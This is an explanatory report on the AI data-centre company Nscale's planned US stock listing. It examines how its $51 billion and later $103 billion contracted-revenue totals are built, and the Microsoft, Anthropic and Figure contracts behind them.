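# Nscale's planned US stock market listing and its contracted revenue

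## What is Nscale, and what did it tell investors in August 2026?

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the AI chips inside them. In early August 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to list its shares in the United States as soon as September, with Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan advising. Its pitch to investors centred on about $51 billion of contracted revenue, which is money customers have agreed to pay over several years, mostly for computing that Nscale has yet to deliver. According to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, the company had sales of roughly $33 million in 2025, about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $100 million in the second. The contracted revenue was about 1,500 times the company's 2025 sales. About 25,000 of Nscale's chips were running, out of nearly 289,000 that were running or promised to customers.

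A second Bloomberg report, on 21 August, said Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*, Bloomberg's unnamed sources again cited the $51 billion figure, said the company had given it to potential investors, and warned that the details could change. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* (2026) noted that the sources did not say how much the listing would value the whole company at. Other data-centre businesses were also turning to the stock market. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust had raised $2 billion in May and Csquare $1.21 billion in July, and Switch had filed for a listing.

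An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. For a US IPO, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The form contains a prospectus with audited accounts, a description of the business and its risks, and the terms of the company's most important contracts. Companies may first submit drafts confidentially. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, found from the regulator's records that Nscale submitted a confidential draft on 17 February 2026 and amended drafts in May, June and August. In August, therefore, the public could not check the $51 billion against a filing and had only press accounts of what the company was telling potential investors.

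Nscale filed publicly on 18 September to list on the New York Stock Exchange, leaving the price and number of shares blank. Its contract total had doubled to $103.4 billion as of 31 August. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* attributed the increase to a large agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and to contracts with other AI developers. By early December, Nscale had not yet listed and was considering the first quarter of 2027 instead, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

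### How a neocloud works

Nscale is what the industry calls a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out computing power on AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers, rent out all kinds of computing. The AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, but the same design also suits training and running AI models.

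A neocloud first needs a site with a large and dependable electricity supply. The industry measures the size of a data centre in megawatts (a thousand make a gigawatt) because power, more than floor space, limits how many chips a building can run. Nidhi Chappell, Nscale's president for AI infrastructure, said in strategy+business' *How neocloud Nscale is navigating the AI infrastructure boom* that a rack of servers used to draw about 6 kilowatts and now draws more than 130. She also said that Nscale's sites use about 1.1 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, with the extra going mainly to cooling. On those figures, one megawatt runs about seven racks. That makes roughly 500 chips if each rack holds 72 GPUs, as in Nvidia's current large systems, and fewer if the racks draw more power.

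The next expense is chips, which cost far more than the land. The technology news site The Information reported in March 2026 that equipping one gigawatt with Nvidia servers costs more than $50 billion. At that rate, the $3 billion that Nscale hoped to raise in its listing would equip about 60 megawatts. Neoclouds therefore borrow heavily to buy chips and try to sign customers before they build.

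The company then rents the machines out, typically for years at a time. Nscale's contracts had an average term of 5.7 years in September, according to The Energy Mag. The neocloud makes money if the rent over that period exceeds what it pays for power, buildings, chips and interest. Chappell estimates that new generations of hardware arrive every 12 to 18 months, so at least three will arrive during a contract of average length. The customer is committed to paying for the outdated hardware until the contract ends. The neocloud then has to find another customer for the old machines, at whatever rent they fetch by that time.

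Microsoft has data centres of its own, but it rents from Nscale, a start-up, because demand for AI computing has grown faster than the hyperscalers can supply it. Wang and Vinn (2026) explained this shortage in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*, when Nscale took on its two banks in February. Chappell said customers now want sites of hundreds of megawatts in 12 months, where they once waited three years. Investors had already seen the model succeed on the stock market. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, listed in March 2025 at a valuation of about $23 billion and was worth around twice that by early 2026. The Information was less impressed, arguing that if demand for AI fades, every company that has borrowed to buy chips to rent out will be in trouble, and the first failure will frighten investors away from the others.

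### From bitcoin mining to a $14.6 billion valuation

Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, is an Australian former coal miner. He later started a recruitment platform for construction workers, and the contacts he made there led him into renewable energy and cryptocurrency mining, according to *This Former Coal Miner Messaged a CEO on LinkedIn* (Sheridan, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The New York Times*. Bitcoin miners fill buildings with computers and run them around the clock on the cheapest electricity they can find. Payne went to inspect one such site, stayed for two weeks and left with a letter of intent to buy a project.

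His mining company, Arkon Energy, began small. Startup Daily's *Bitcoin mining startup Arkon Energy raises $2.6 million in pre-seed capital* described plans for 44 megawatts of mining on renewable power, about as much as 14,000 homes use. A bitcoin miner already has power contracts and buildings that can carry a heavy electrical load, which made the move to AI easier. Nscale launched in May 2024, five months after a $30 million seed round, according to Built In's *Nscale Secures $155M Series A to Fund Expansion in Europe, North America*. It ran a 60-megawatt data centre at Glomfjord in Norway that had belonged to Arkon, according to Coinlive.

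Nscale seems to have separated from Arkon gradually, though accounts of the company usually say that Arkon spun it out in 2024. Coinlive, reporting the funding round of December 2024, still placed Nscale under Arkon, and The Information wrote in March 2026 that Nscale appeared to have been independent for about six months. Rijo found that a reorganisation in May 2026 reunited the two, at least on paper, under a new English parent company, Nscale Limited. The shares that would go on sale are in Nscale Limited, so its new shareholders would also own part of Arkon.

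The December 2024 Series A round raised $155 million. Sandton Capital Partners led it, and one of Sandton's founders, Rael Nurick, now sits on Nscale's board. Kestrel, the fund that had led Arkon's first round, invested again. Its general partner, Philippe Sachs, was Nscale's chairman at the time, according to UKTN (2024).

A project in Norway changed the scale of the business. Around the time he founded Nscale, Payne sent an unsolicited LinkedIn message to Øyvind Eriksen, the chief executive of the Norwegian industrial group Aker, proposing that they build data centres on cheap Nordic power. Eriksen agreed and later joined the board. In July 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture to build a large site in Norway, with OpenAI as its intended main customer. Two months later Aker led a $1.1 billion Series B round, which Nscale (2025) called the largest in European history. Bloomberg's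 *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker contributed $285 million of that in cash and land, in return for 9.3% of the company. Those terms imply that Nscale was worth about $3.1 billion, the same figure Wang and Vinn gave.

On 1 October 2025, six days after the Series B, Nscale (2025) announced another $433 million from backers that included Dell, Nokia and Nvidia, the maker of its chips. They invested through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which investors pay at once and receive shares later, normally at the next round that sets a share price. Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries led that round, the Series C, in March 2026. Nscale (2026) reported raising $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, nearly five times its valuation less than six months earlier.

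The $2 billion includes the $433 million from October. Counting that money only once, Nscale raised about $3.3 billion in equity from its seed round through its Series C. The listing would have raised almost as much.

With the Series C, Nscale took full ownership of the Norwegian joint venture, and Aker remained a leading shareholder. A US lobbying registration from July 2026 lists an Aker subsidiary as the owner of 22.68% of Nscale (Clerk of the House of Representatives, 2026). The joint-venture deal and Aker's part in the Series C presumably account for most of the rise from 9.3%.

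Three well-known directors also joined in March: Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer of Meta; Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who later ran Meta's global affairs; and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo who sits on the board of Berkshire Hathaway. The Information called Sandberg and Clegg "the requisite bold-face names". The managers may matter more than the directors, because Nscale's main difficulty is construction. Chappell used to head AI infrastructure at Microsoft, now one of Nscale's largest customers, and Nscale's web page *Building the Next Frontier for AI* lists a president of data centres who led Oracle's worldwide data-centre construction.

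### The case for owning every layer

Nscale argues that it should be valued more highly than other neoclouds because it is vertically integrated. It says it owns the power supply, the buildings, the chips and the software, while most of its competitors "just buy GPUs and rent them", as Payne put it in July. The company says ownership makes its computing cheaper, because it can put data centres where electricity costs least and pass the saving on. It also says it can build faster, because it can design a building around the next generation of chips before they arrive and does not have to wait for a landlord or a utility. Chappell described prefabricated sections and computer simulations of whole sites, which let engineers find cooling problems months before the equipment is delivered.

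Two acquisitions in 2026 were meant to supply the layers that Nscale lacked. On 17 March Nscale (2026) announced that it would buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, the developer of the Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Monarch covers up to 2,250 acres and is to have its own power plant, with 2 gigawatts running by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts planned for 2031. The seller was seven weeks old, according to The Information, and one of its two sponsors, 8090 Industries, had co-led Nscale's Series C the week before, so one of Nscale's principal investors had an interest on both sides of the deal.

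The software came from Anyscale, a company based on Ray, an open-source program that spreads a single AI job across many servers. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale buys AI infrastructure optimization startup Anyscale for reported $1.65B* (2026) explained that Ray can automatically replace a server that fails while training a model, and that it keeps models and their data on the same machine to reduce network traffic. Anyscale sells a managed version of Ray with monitoring tools. On 30 July, days before the first reports of the $51 billion, Nscale (2026) announced the agreement to buy Anyscale. It did not disclose the terms. The purchase still needed regulators' approval, and Nscale expected to complete it in the second half of the year. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) attributed the price of about $1.65 billion to one person who spoke to Bloomberg. That is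 slightly more than the new money Nscale had raised in its Series C, excluding the October SAFE.

How much of this sets Nscale apart is debatable. Wang and Vinn, writing before either deal, defined a neocloud as a company that owns its data centres, chips and software, and they named CoreWeave as another example. By that definition, integration is every neocloud's business model. Nscale also did not always own the buildings. In its funding announcements of September and October 2025, it described services delivered from "Nscale-owned and colocated data centres", and colocation means renting space in someone else's data centre. Anyscale gave its Ray software to an independent foundation in 2025, so any rival can run it for free, and Anyscale's customers can still use other companies' hardware. Nscale would be paying for about 200 specialists, a commercial product and a list of clients.

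The argument is strongest for power, because a company that generates its own electricity does not have to wait for a grid connection. But when Nscale promised savings in 2025, it was talking about Norway, which has some of the cheapest renewable energy in the world, and even then it gave no figure. Monarch, in West Virginia, will burn natural gas in roughly 1,000 Caterpillar generators because the larger equipment normally used has a waiting list of several years, The Information reported. This may well be the fastest way to get 2 gigawatts, but as of August 2026 Nscale had not shown that it was cheap, and the first of that power was still more than a year away.

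By integrating, Nscale has also chosen to finance all of the construction itself, whereas a neocloud that rents its buildings and buys power from a utility leaves much of that cost to others. The Next Web's main objection to the company's pitch was that the $51 billion came with a great deal of debt. It said investors would have to decide whether Nscale was a superior cloud company or "a leveraged bet".

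## What does $51 billion of contracted revenue mean?

Nscale calls its contracted revenue total contract value, or TCV, and the press also calls it a backlog. It is the full sum due over the life of the signed contracts. In August, The Next Web relayed a caution from the news site Tech Funding News that a multi-year deal counts in full toward the total as soon as both sides sign, possibly years before any chip is running. Nscale records the revenue from that deal in its accounts much later, and gradually.

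### One contract from signature to final payment

Suppose a customer signs a contract on 1 January 2027 to rent a cluster of AI chips from Nscale for six years at $1 billion a year, or $6 billion in all. Six years is close to the average length of Nscale's contracts. Nscale needs 18 months to build the cluster, so the service runs from 1 July 2028 to 30 June 2034. The customer pays a $600 million deposit at signing. Nscale credits the deposit against later bills, so the customer pays $900 million a year once the service is running.

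On the day of signing, Nscale adds $6 billion to its TCV but records no revenue, because under accounting rules, a company can generally record revenue only as it delivers the service. Nscale records the $600 million deposit as cash and a matching liability, not as revenue, because it still owes the customer that much computing.

The accounting measure of signed business is called remaining performance obligations. It is the contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognised, and companies report it in the notes to their accounts. For the invented contract, it also starts at $6 billion, provided the customer cannot back out.

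On 1 July 2028 the customer accepts the machines and the service begins. The whole $6 billion becomes active TCV, the part of the total from contracts whose service has started, although Nscale has not yet earned any of it. Nscale then records about $2.7 million of revenue a day, and its remaining performance obligations fall by the same amount.

| Date (all amounts in $ billion) | TCV | Active TCV | Remaining performance obligations | Cash received to date | Revenue recognised to date |
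|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 (signing) | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 July 2028 (service starts) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 July 2029 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 July 2031 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 30 June 2034 (last day) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Remaining performance obligations and recognised revenue always add up to the TCV, which stays at $6 billion. By July 2031 Nscale has already earned half of that, so anyone who took TCV for future revenue would count that half twice.

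For Nscale, the method of counting hardly matters yet because practically all of the contracted revenue is still to be earned. Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, gave the company's preliminary revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $307.5 million. Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures that Rijo took from the prospectus gives about $360 million in almost three years, or a third of 1% of the latest contract total.

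TCV and remaining performance obligations can also differ on the first day. No accounting standard defines TCV, so each company decides what goes into it. Under the stricter rules for remaining performance obligations, a company generally has to leave out options that the customer has not yet used. If the customer can leave early without a substantial penalty, the company can count only the years the customer is committed to. Suppose the invented customer could leave without penalty after the fourth year. Nscale could still announce a $6 billion contract, but its remaining performance obligations would be $4 billion.

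### What Nscale puts in the total

In its September filing, Nscale reported "active and contracted" total contract value (TCV), which combines contracts already in service with signed contracts whose data centres are not yet ready. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) described the measure as covering customer agreements over their terms, rather than sales Nscale has recorded.

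The $103.4 billion total appears to include the most that customers could pay. Nscale said its two largest customers had committed to up to about $43.8 billion (Microsoft, by the end of 2033) and up to about $44.6 billion (Anthropic). Together, those maximums come to $88.4 billion, or 85% of the total, which matches the share EconoTimes gave for the two customers. EconoTimes may have calculated its percentage from the same figures, in which case the match is not evidence that Nscale counted the maximums. But if Nscale had counted much less, its other customers would have to account for well over the remaining $15 billion.

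The total seems to exclude options. Microsoft had an option to more than double its agreement to rent computing at a data centre in Texas. Stock Analysis' *Nscale Stock* (2026), a page that collects news about the company, includes a *Financial Times* report from early November that Microsoft would not use the option. About a week later, Nscale published a higher contract total than August's. If the August total had included an option worth billions of dollars, the new total should have been lower, unless Nscale had signed enough new business to offset the loss. Nscale presumably also excludes unused rights to extend a contract, since these are options too.

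Nscale also seems to leave out deals still under discussion. In October, the press reported that it was in talks with Anthropic about a second agreement worth roughly $45 billion, but the November total included nothing of that size.

Nscale seems to count only signed contracts, each at its maximum value. That is stricter than the test some start-ups apply to their "pipeline", but looser than the accounting rules, which would require a company to work out how much of each maximum the customer is bound to pay.

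### The total since the end of 2025

Nscale has published TCV figures for three dates. The August pitch to investors, known only through the press, falls between the first two.

| Date | Total TCV | Active TCV | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $38.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.3% |
| Early August 2026 (pitch) | about $51 billion | – | – |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 2.5% |
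| 12 November 2026 (amended filing) | $105.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 6.0% |

The total grew by about $13 billion in the seven months before the pitch. Some of that growth probably came from Microsoft, which agreed in the spring to take capacity in Norway that OpenAI had planned to rent. The total then doubled in a few weeks and has barely changed since.

Active TCV rose by $2.1 billion in the first eight months of 2026 and by another $3.8 billion in about the next ten weeks, so Nscale was bringing data centres into service faster in the autumn. Yearly sales increase by much less than $3.8 billion, because a contract's full value is added to active TCV when the contract becomes active. Spread over the average contract length of 5.7 years, $3.8 billion comes to about $670 million a year.

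Active TCV could become harder to interpret once the Anthropic site opens. Under one of the Anthropic agreements, Nscale will deliver the capacity in tranches, and according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), the service term for each tranche begins only when Anthropic accepts it. If Nscale classed the whole agreement as active when Anthropic accepted the first tranche, active TCV would jump while many of the machines were still on order. If Nscale reclassified the value one tranche at a time, active TCV would rise in step with construction.

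### Where the other $52 billion came from

The total rose by about $52.4 billion between the August pitch and the end of that month. The agreements that Anthropic signed on 25 August account for up to $44.6 billion of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* reported that they run for six years and cover about 460 megawatts of capacity. The Energy Mag attributed the rest of the increase, about $7.8 billion, to contracts with other AI developers.

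Capacity figures offer a way to check that explanation. In early August, The Next Web reported that Nscale had 831 megawatts. Most of this must have been capacity that Nscale had promised to customers but not yet built, since only about 25,000 chips were running. By the end of the month, according to EconoTimes, the figure was 1,370 megawatts, an increase of 539. Anthropic accounts for 460 of the added megawatts, which leaves about 79. Anthropic is to pay about $97 million per megawatt over the life of its agreements. If the remaining $7.8 billion paid for the remaining 79 megawatts, the price was about $99 million per megawatt. Several of these inputs are rounded, so the true prices may not be this close, but the match suggests that Nscale sold new capacity in August and did not simply put a higher value on old contracts.

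One of the buyers may have been Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots. Around the start of September, Nscale announced that Figure had committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing, with service starting in the second half of 2027. If Figure signed by 31 August, about $4.3 billion of the increase remains unexplained.

If Figure signed later, the whole $7.8 billion is unexplained, and the November total is also hard to explain. The total rose by only $2.4 billion between the end of August and 12 November, which is less than Figure's commitment alone, so contracts worth at least $1.1 billion would have had to drop out in that time. That could have happened, since Microsoft withdrew in October from a deal for a data centre in Britain. But the simpler explanation is that Figure's commitment was already in the August total.

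Either way, customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic became more important in August. Subtracting Microsoft's maximum of $43.8 billion from the $51 billion leaves about $7 billion for everyone else's contracts at the time of the pitch. By the end of the month, those contracts were worth about $15 billion, assuming Microsoft's commitments had not changed.

### Dividing by 5.7 years

In documents for potential investors, Nscale converted a multi-year total into a yearly figure, which is easier to compare with a company's annual sales. Dividing $103 billion by the average contract term of 5.7 years gives about $18 billion a year. The Energy Mag noted that the numbers were illustrative and not formal revenue guidance.

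One problem with this division is that contracts start and end at different times. Suppose Nscale had a second invented contract, also worth $6 billion over six years, but with service starting in July 2031. The total would be $12 billion and the average term six years, so the division would give $2 billion a year. Nscale would earn that much only in the middle three years, when both contracts were running. It would earn $1 billion a year in the three years before and the three years after.

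Nscale's real contracts are similarly staggered. Microsoft's payments are due to end by December 2033. The Anthropic site should start operating in late 2027, and each tranche has its own start date. To take in $18 billion in a single year, Nscale would have to finish all of this capacity before the earlier contracts began to run out.

Dividing total contract value by the average contract length can also give the wrong annual revenue. For example, a company with one contract worth $90 billion over six years and another worth $10 billion over two earns $20 billion a year while both are running ($15 billion from the first and $5 billion from the second). The simple average of the two terms is four years, which gives $25 billion a year. Weighting the average by contract value gives 5.6 years and about $17.9 billion a year. The division is exact only when all the contracts have the same length,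 and Nscale's contracts differ in length.

The shortcut works better for contracts already in service. Dividing Nscale's active TCV by 5.7 gives estimated sales of about $460 million a year at the end of August, when active TCV was $2.6 billion, and about $1.1 billion a year in November, when it was $6.4 billion. Actual revenue in the third quarter, which ended between those two dates, was about $167 million, or nearly $670 million a year, which falls between the two estimates. But $18 billion is 27 times that annual rate, and nearly all of the difference would have to come from data centres that were not yet in service.

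### What an investor can learn from the total

TCV is good evidence of demand. Large companies have signed contracts for Nscale's computing at agreed prices, and many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", which means the customer must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If the market price of computing falls, Nscale can keep charging the agreed price until the contract ends.

Dividing the total by the capacity under contract also gives a rough idea of what customers are paying. This was about $61 million per megawatt at the time of the August pitch, and nearly $100 million for the new business signed later that month. The increase may reflect newer chips, which cost more and do more work per megawatt, or differences in contract length, rather than better bargaining by Nscale.

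But a fixed price also protects the customer, because Nscale cannot simply raise the rent if generators, chips or loans cost more than it expected. TCV does not show what those costs will be. In December 2025 WhiteFiber, an American data-centre company, announced that Nscale would rent 40 megawatts of space from it for ten years, and put the total contract value at about $865 million. WhiteFiber can count that sum as future revenue, but it is a cost to Nscale. The commitment is also longer than those of Nscale's own customers, which average 5.7 years. The sums for chips and buildings are far larger. According to Dina, the Anthropic campus alone needs at least $30 billion more.

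TCV also doesn't reflect when the money arrives. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the payments under the invented $6 billion contract are worth about $4.2 billion on the day of signing, because most of them arrive years later. If Nscale finished the cluster six months late, that value would drop by about another $170 million and Nscale's 2028 revenue from the contract would fall from $500 million to zero, but the TCV would still be $6 billion. Such a delay is plausible, since EconoTimes reported that Nscale's site at Glomfjord in Norway was six months behind schedule in October.

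A long enough delay can reduce the total as well. Nscale's customer contracts set delivery dates, with penalties for missing them, and Anthropic may cancel part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline. Take-or-pay terms offer little protection against such a cancellation, because they only oblige a customer to pay for capacity that Nscale has delivered. Nscale would lose the revenue from the cancelled part and still owe whatever it had borrowed to build it.

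## What have Microsoft and the smaller customers signed?

Microsoft has committed up to about $43.8 billion to Nscale by the end of 2033 under a series of contracts, which the companies began announcing in September 2025. The companies named four sites: Narvik in Arctic Norway, a campus in Texas, Sines in Portugal, and Loughton in Essex, on the edge of London. Microsoft pulled out of Loughton in October 2026.

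### Microsoft's contracts, site by site

In October 2025, Nscale (2025) said the agreements for the four sites covered about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in total. The next spring, Microsoft also contracted for Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. Nscale (2026) announced an extension at Narvik in April, and three weeks later it announced one at Sines that was more than twice as large (Nscale, 2026).

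| Site | Announced | Chips for Microsoft | Planned start of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | September 2025 | about 52,000 GB300 | 2026 |
| Loughton, Britain (Microsoft has withdrawn) | September 2025 | about 23,000 GB300 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Texas, United States | October 2025 | about 104,000 GB300 | in phases from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | October 2025 | about 12,600 GB300 | first quarter of 2026 |
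| Narvik, extension | April 2026 | more than 30,000 Rubin | 2027 |
| Sines, extension | May 2026 | more than 66,000 Rubin | late 2027 |

Nscale did not announce prices, but the press reported some. European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* gave $6.2 billion for the first Narvik contract and up to $14 billion for Texas and the first contract at Sines. The Narvik figure comes to about $119,000 per chip. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Exits Stargate Norway as Microsoft Takes Over With 30,000+ Nvidia GPUs*, Microsoft said its Narvik agreement runs for five years, so the rent is about $2.70 per chip per hour.

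The $14 billion figure is weaker evidence. The *Financial Times* estimated it from the price per chip in comparable contracts, according to National Technology's *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. It works out to $120,000 per chip, almost exactly the Narvik price, so the *Financial Times* may have applied that price to more chips.

If both figures are about right, they account for $20.2 billion of Microsoft's $43.8 billion. The two extensions would then make up most of the other $23.6 billion, or roughly $245,000 for each Rubin chip, twice the price of a GB300. This estimate is rough because Nscale gave minimum numbers for the Rubin chips, the $43.8 billion is a maximum, and some of it may belong to Loughton.

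The contracts also commit Nscale to spending. At Sines, where it rents space from the developer Start Campus, the May extension came with €230 million of investment in shared infrastructure and €465 million in a second, 200-megawatt building. Nscale leases the Texas site from Ionic Digital.

Nscale announced in October 2025 that Microsoft had an option on another 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027, and the trade press repeated this. Nscale corrected the announcement on 5 November 2026, withdrawing that claim, at about the time the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft would not use the option. If the correction is right, Microsoft had no option to turn down. The site could still grow to 700 megawatts, but Microsoft has contracted for only about 240.

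### OpenAI leaves Norway and pauses in Britain

Nscale and Aker announced their Norwegian site in July 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was to be what Bloomberg called an anchor customer, a large tenant whose rent justifies building the site. The partners named the project "Stargate Norway", after OpenAI's programme for expanding its data-centre capacity, and set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

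OpenAI discussed renting capacity at Narvik but did not reach an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft took the capacity instead in April 2026, through the extension for 30,000 Rubin chips. Particle.news reported that OpenAI said it was negotiating to rent computing from Microsoft, which suited its existing commitments to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's models could therefore still run on Nscale's machines in Norway, but Microsoft would owe Nscale the rent whether or not OpenAI paid Microsoft.

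The British project, Stargate UK, was even less definite. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (September 2025) said only that the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. It named only one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, which Computer Weekly described as having about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity. On 9 April 2026, after the quarter had ended, OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also pointed to OpenAI's finances, since the company was cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing.

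Google would take OpenAI's place in Britain under a plan that Bloomberg reported in September, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. The plan would add nothing to Nscale's total contract value (TCV) until Google signed.

OpenAI's departure did not reduce TCV either, because OpenAI had signed nothing that counted towards it. TCV in Norway probably rose, since Microsoft signed a contract for capacity that had not been under contract. But for nine months Nscale had benefited from the publicity of having OpenAI as a customer, even though OpenAI had no obligation to pay it.

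### The West Virginia letter of intent

Microsoft's largest announced deal with Nscale was a letter of intent, which records what two companies hope to agree and usually leaves both free to walk away. Forkast described this one as non-binding. Under the letter, which Nscale (2026) announced on 17 March 2026, Microsoft would take up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, in stages from late 2027. The deal covered about 430,000 Rubin chips, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). That is about 50% more chips than Microsoft's contracts cover.

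Microsoft withdrew from talks about Monarch over the summer. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) cites one unnamed person as saying that Microsoft had been reviewing its data centres and how much of their power came from on-site generators. Monarch is to run entirely on its own power plant, so if the source is right, Nscale's largest customer had doubts about the feature that Nscale presents as its advantage. Google's talks about Monarch also failed, after it reviewed its computing needs and spending.

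Anthropic then agreed to rent the first of three planned buildings. The building's 460 megawatts are about a third of what Microsoft had considered, Schulz reported for West Virginia's public broadcaster in *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client*.

As late as 21 August, SiliconANGLE still called Microsoft the campus's anchor tenant and wrote that it had "commissioned" the 1.35 gigawatts. The same article reported the $51 billion of contracted revenue. That figure cannot have included West Virginia, though a reader could easily have concluded that it did. At the price per megawatt that Anthropic agreed a few days later, 1.35 gigawatts would have been worth about $130 billion.

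### Loughton

Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton project even though it had gone further than a letter of intent. Nscale and Microsoft announced the project in September 2025, during the US president's state visit to Britain, as the country's largest AI supercomputer. Nscale pledged £2 billion to build the data centre, which would start at 50 megawatts and could grow to 90. Microsoft's involvement was part of a $30 billion programme of investment in Britain between 2025 and 2028. The BBC reported that Microsoft would fund the supercomputer, while Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), an AFP report, described an agreement to lease computing capacity from Nscale. Only lease payments would count towards Nscale's TCV.

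The building was to open in the last quarter of 2026, with the chips serving Microsoft from early 2027. In March, Nscale was still aiming to open it in 2026, but in July The Next Web reported that the grid could not connect the site in time. The authorities eventually told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s.

Loughton is in a long queue for a grid connection. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity that British projects had contracted to draw from the grid rose from 41 gigawatts to 125, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). The energy regulator, Ofgem, attributed at least 80 gigawatts to data centres and suspects that many of the projects are speculative. It has proposed charging developers £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt to hold a place, refundable once the project has power but forfeited if it drops out. A 90-megawatt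 project would pay between £21 million and £64 million. The fee might shorten the queue, but Ofgem was still consulting on it in September.

On 18 October *The Telegraph* reported that Microsoft had terminated its agreement. The newspaper gave no reason (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*), although a wait of several years for electricity seems a sufficient one. The BBC confirmed the withdrawal the next day. Microsoft declined to comment. Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power and other British sites. It called its relationship with Microsoft "strong and long-term" and said the grid problem had "no impact on our other contracts". The two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, but Loughton has lost its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes'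 *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

Neither company has disclosed the contract's value. At the Narvik price, 23,040 chips would bring in about $2.7 billion. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) gives a reported value of $24 billion for the four original Microsoft projects. Subtracting $20.2 billion for the other three leaves a second estimate of $3.8 billion. Loughton was therefore probably worth around 3% or 4% of the $103.4 billion total that Nscale had published a month earlier.

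Microsoft's withdrawal may have taken nothing off the total, because Nscale may already have stopped counting Loughton. In early August Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips running or under contract. Microsoft's announced orders come to about 288,000 with Loughton and 265,000 without it. If Loughton was in the count, only about 1,000 chips were left for all the other customers, whose contracts were worth some $7 billion, or millions of dollars per chip. So unless Microsoft's orders had changed since Nscale announced them, Nscale had probably dropped Loughton from the count by August, soon after the news about the grid.

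If Nscale was still counting Loughton, the withdrawal should have lowered the total by about $3 billion. Instead, the total had risen by $2.4 billion by mid-November, which would have required more than $5 billion of new business.

### Figure and the other customers

Customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic had contracts worth about $15 billion at the end of August. The largest of these with a publicly named customer is with the robot maker Figure, which is due to pay an initial $3.5 billion for computing under a deal Nscale announced on 3 September, according to *Nscale Pre-IPO $3.5B Targets NYSE as Compute Landlord Thesis Reaches Public Markets* (Park, 2026). This is separate from the $3.5 billion that Nscale had raised from investors ahead of its listing, according to press reports at the time.

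Figure's contract is about 3% of the total, roughly the same as Loughton. Microsoft can pay from the profits of its existing businesses, but Figure is a young company still developing its robots and may well need to raise more money from investors to pay for several years of computing. TCV is not adjusted for this difference.

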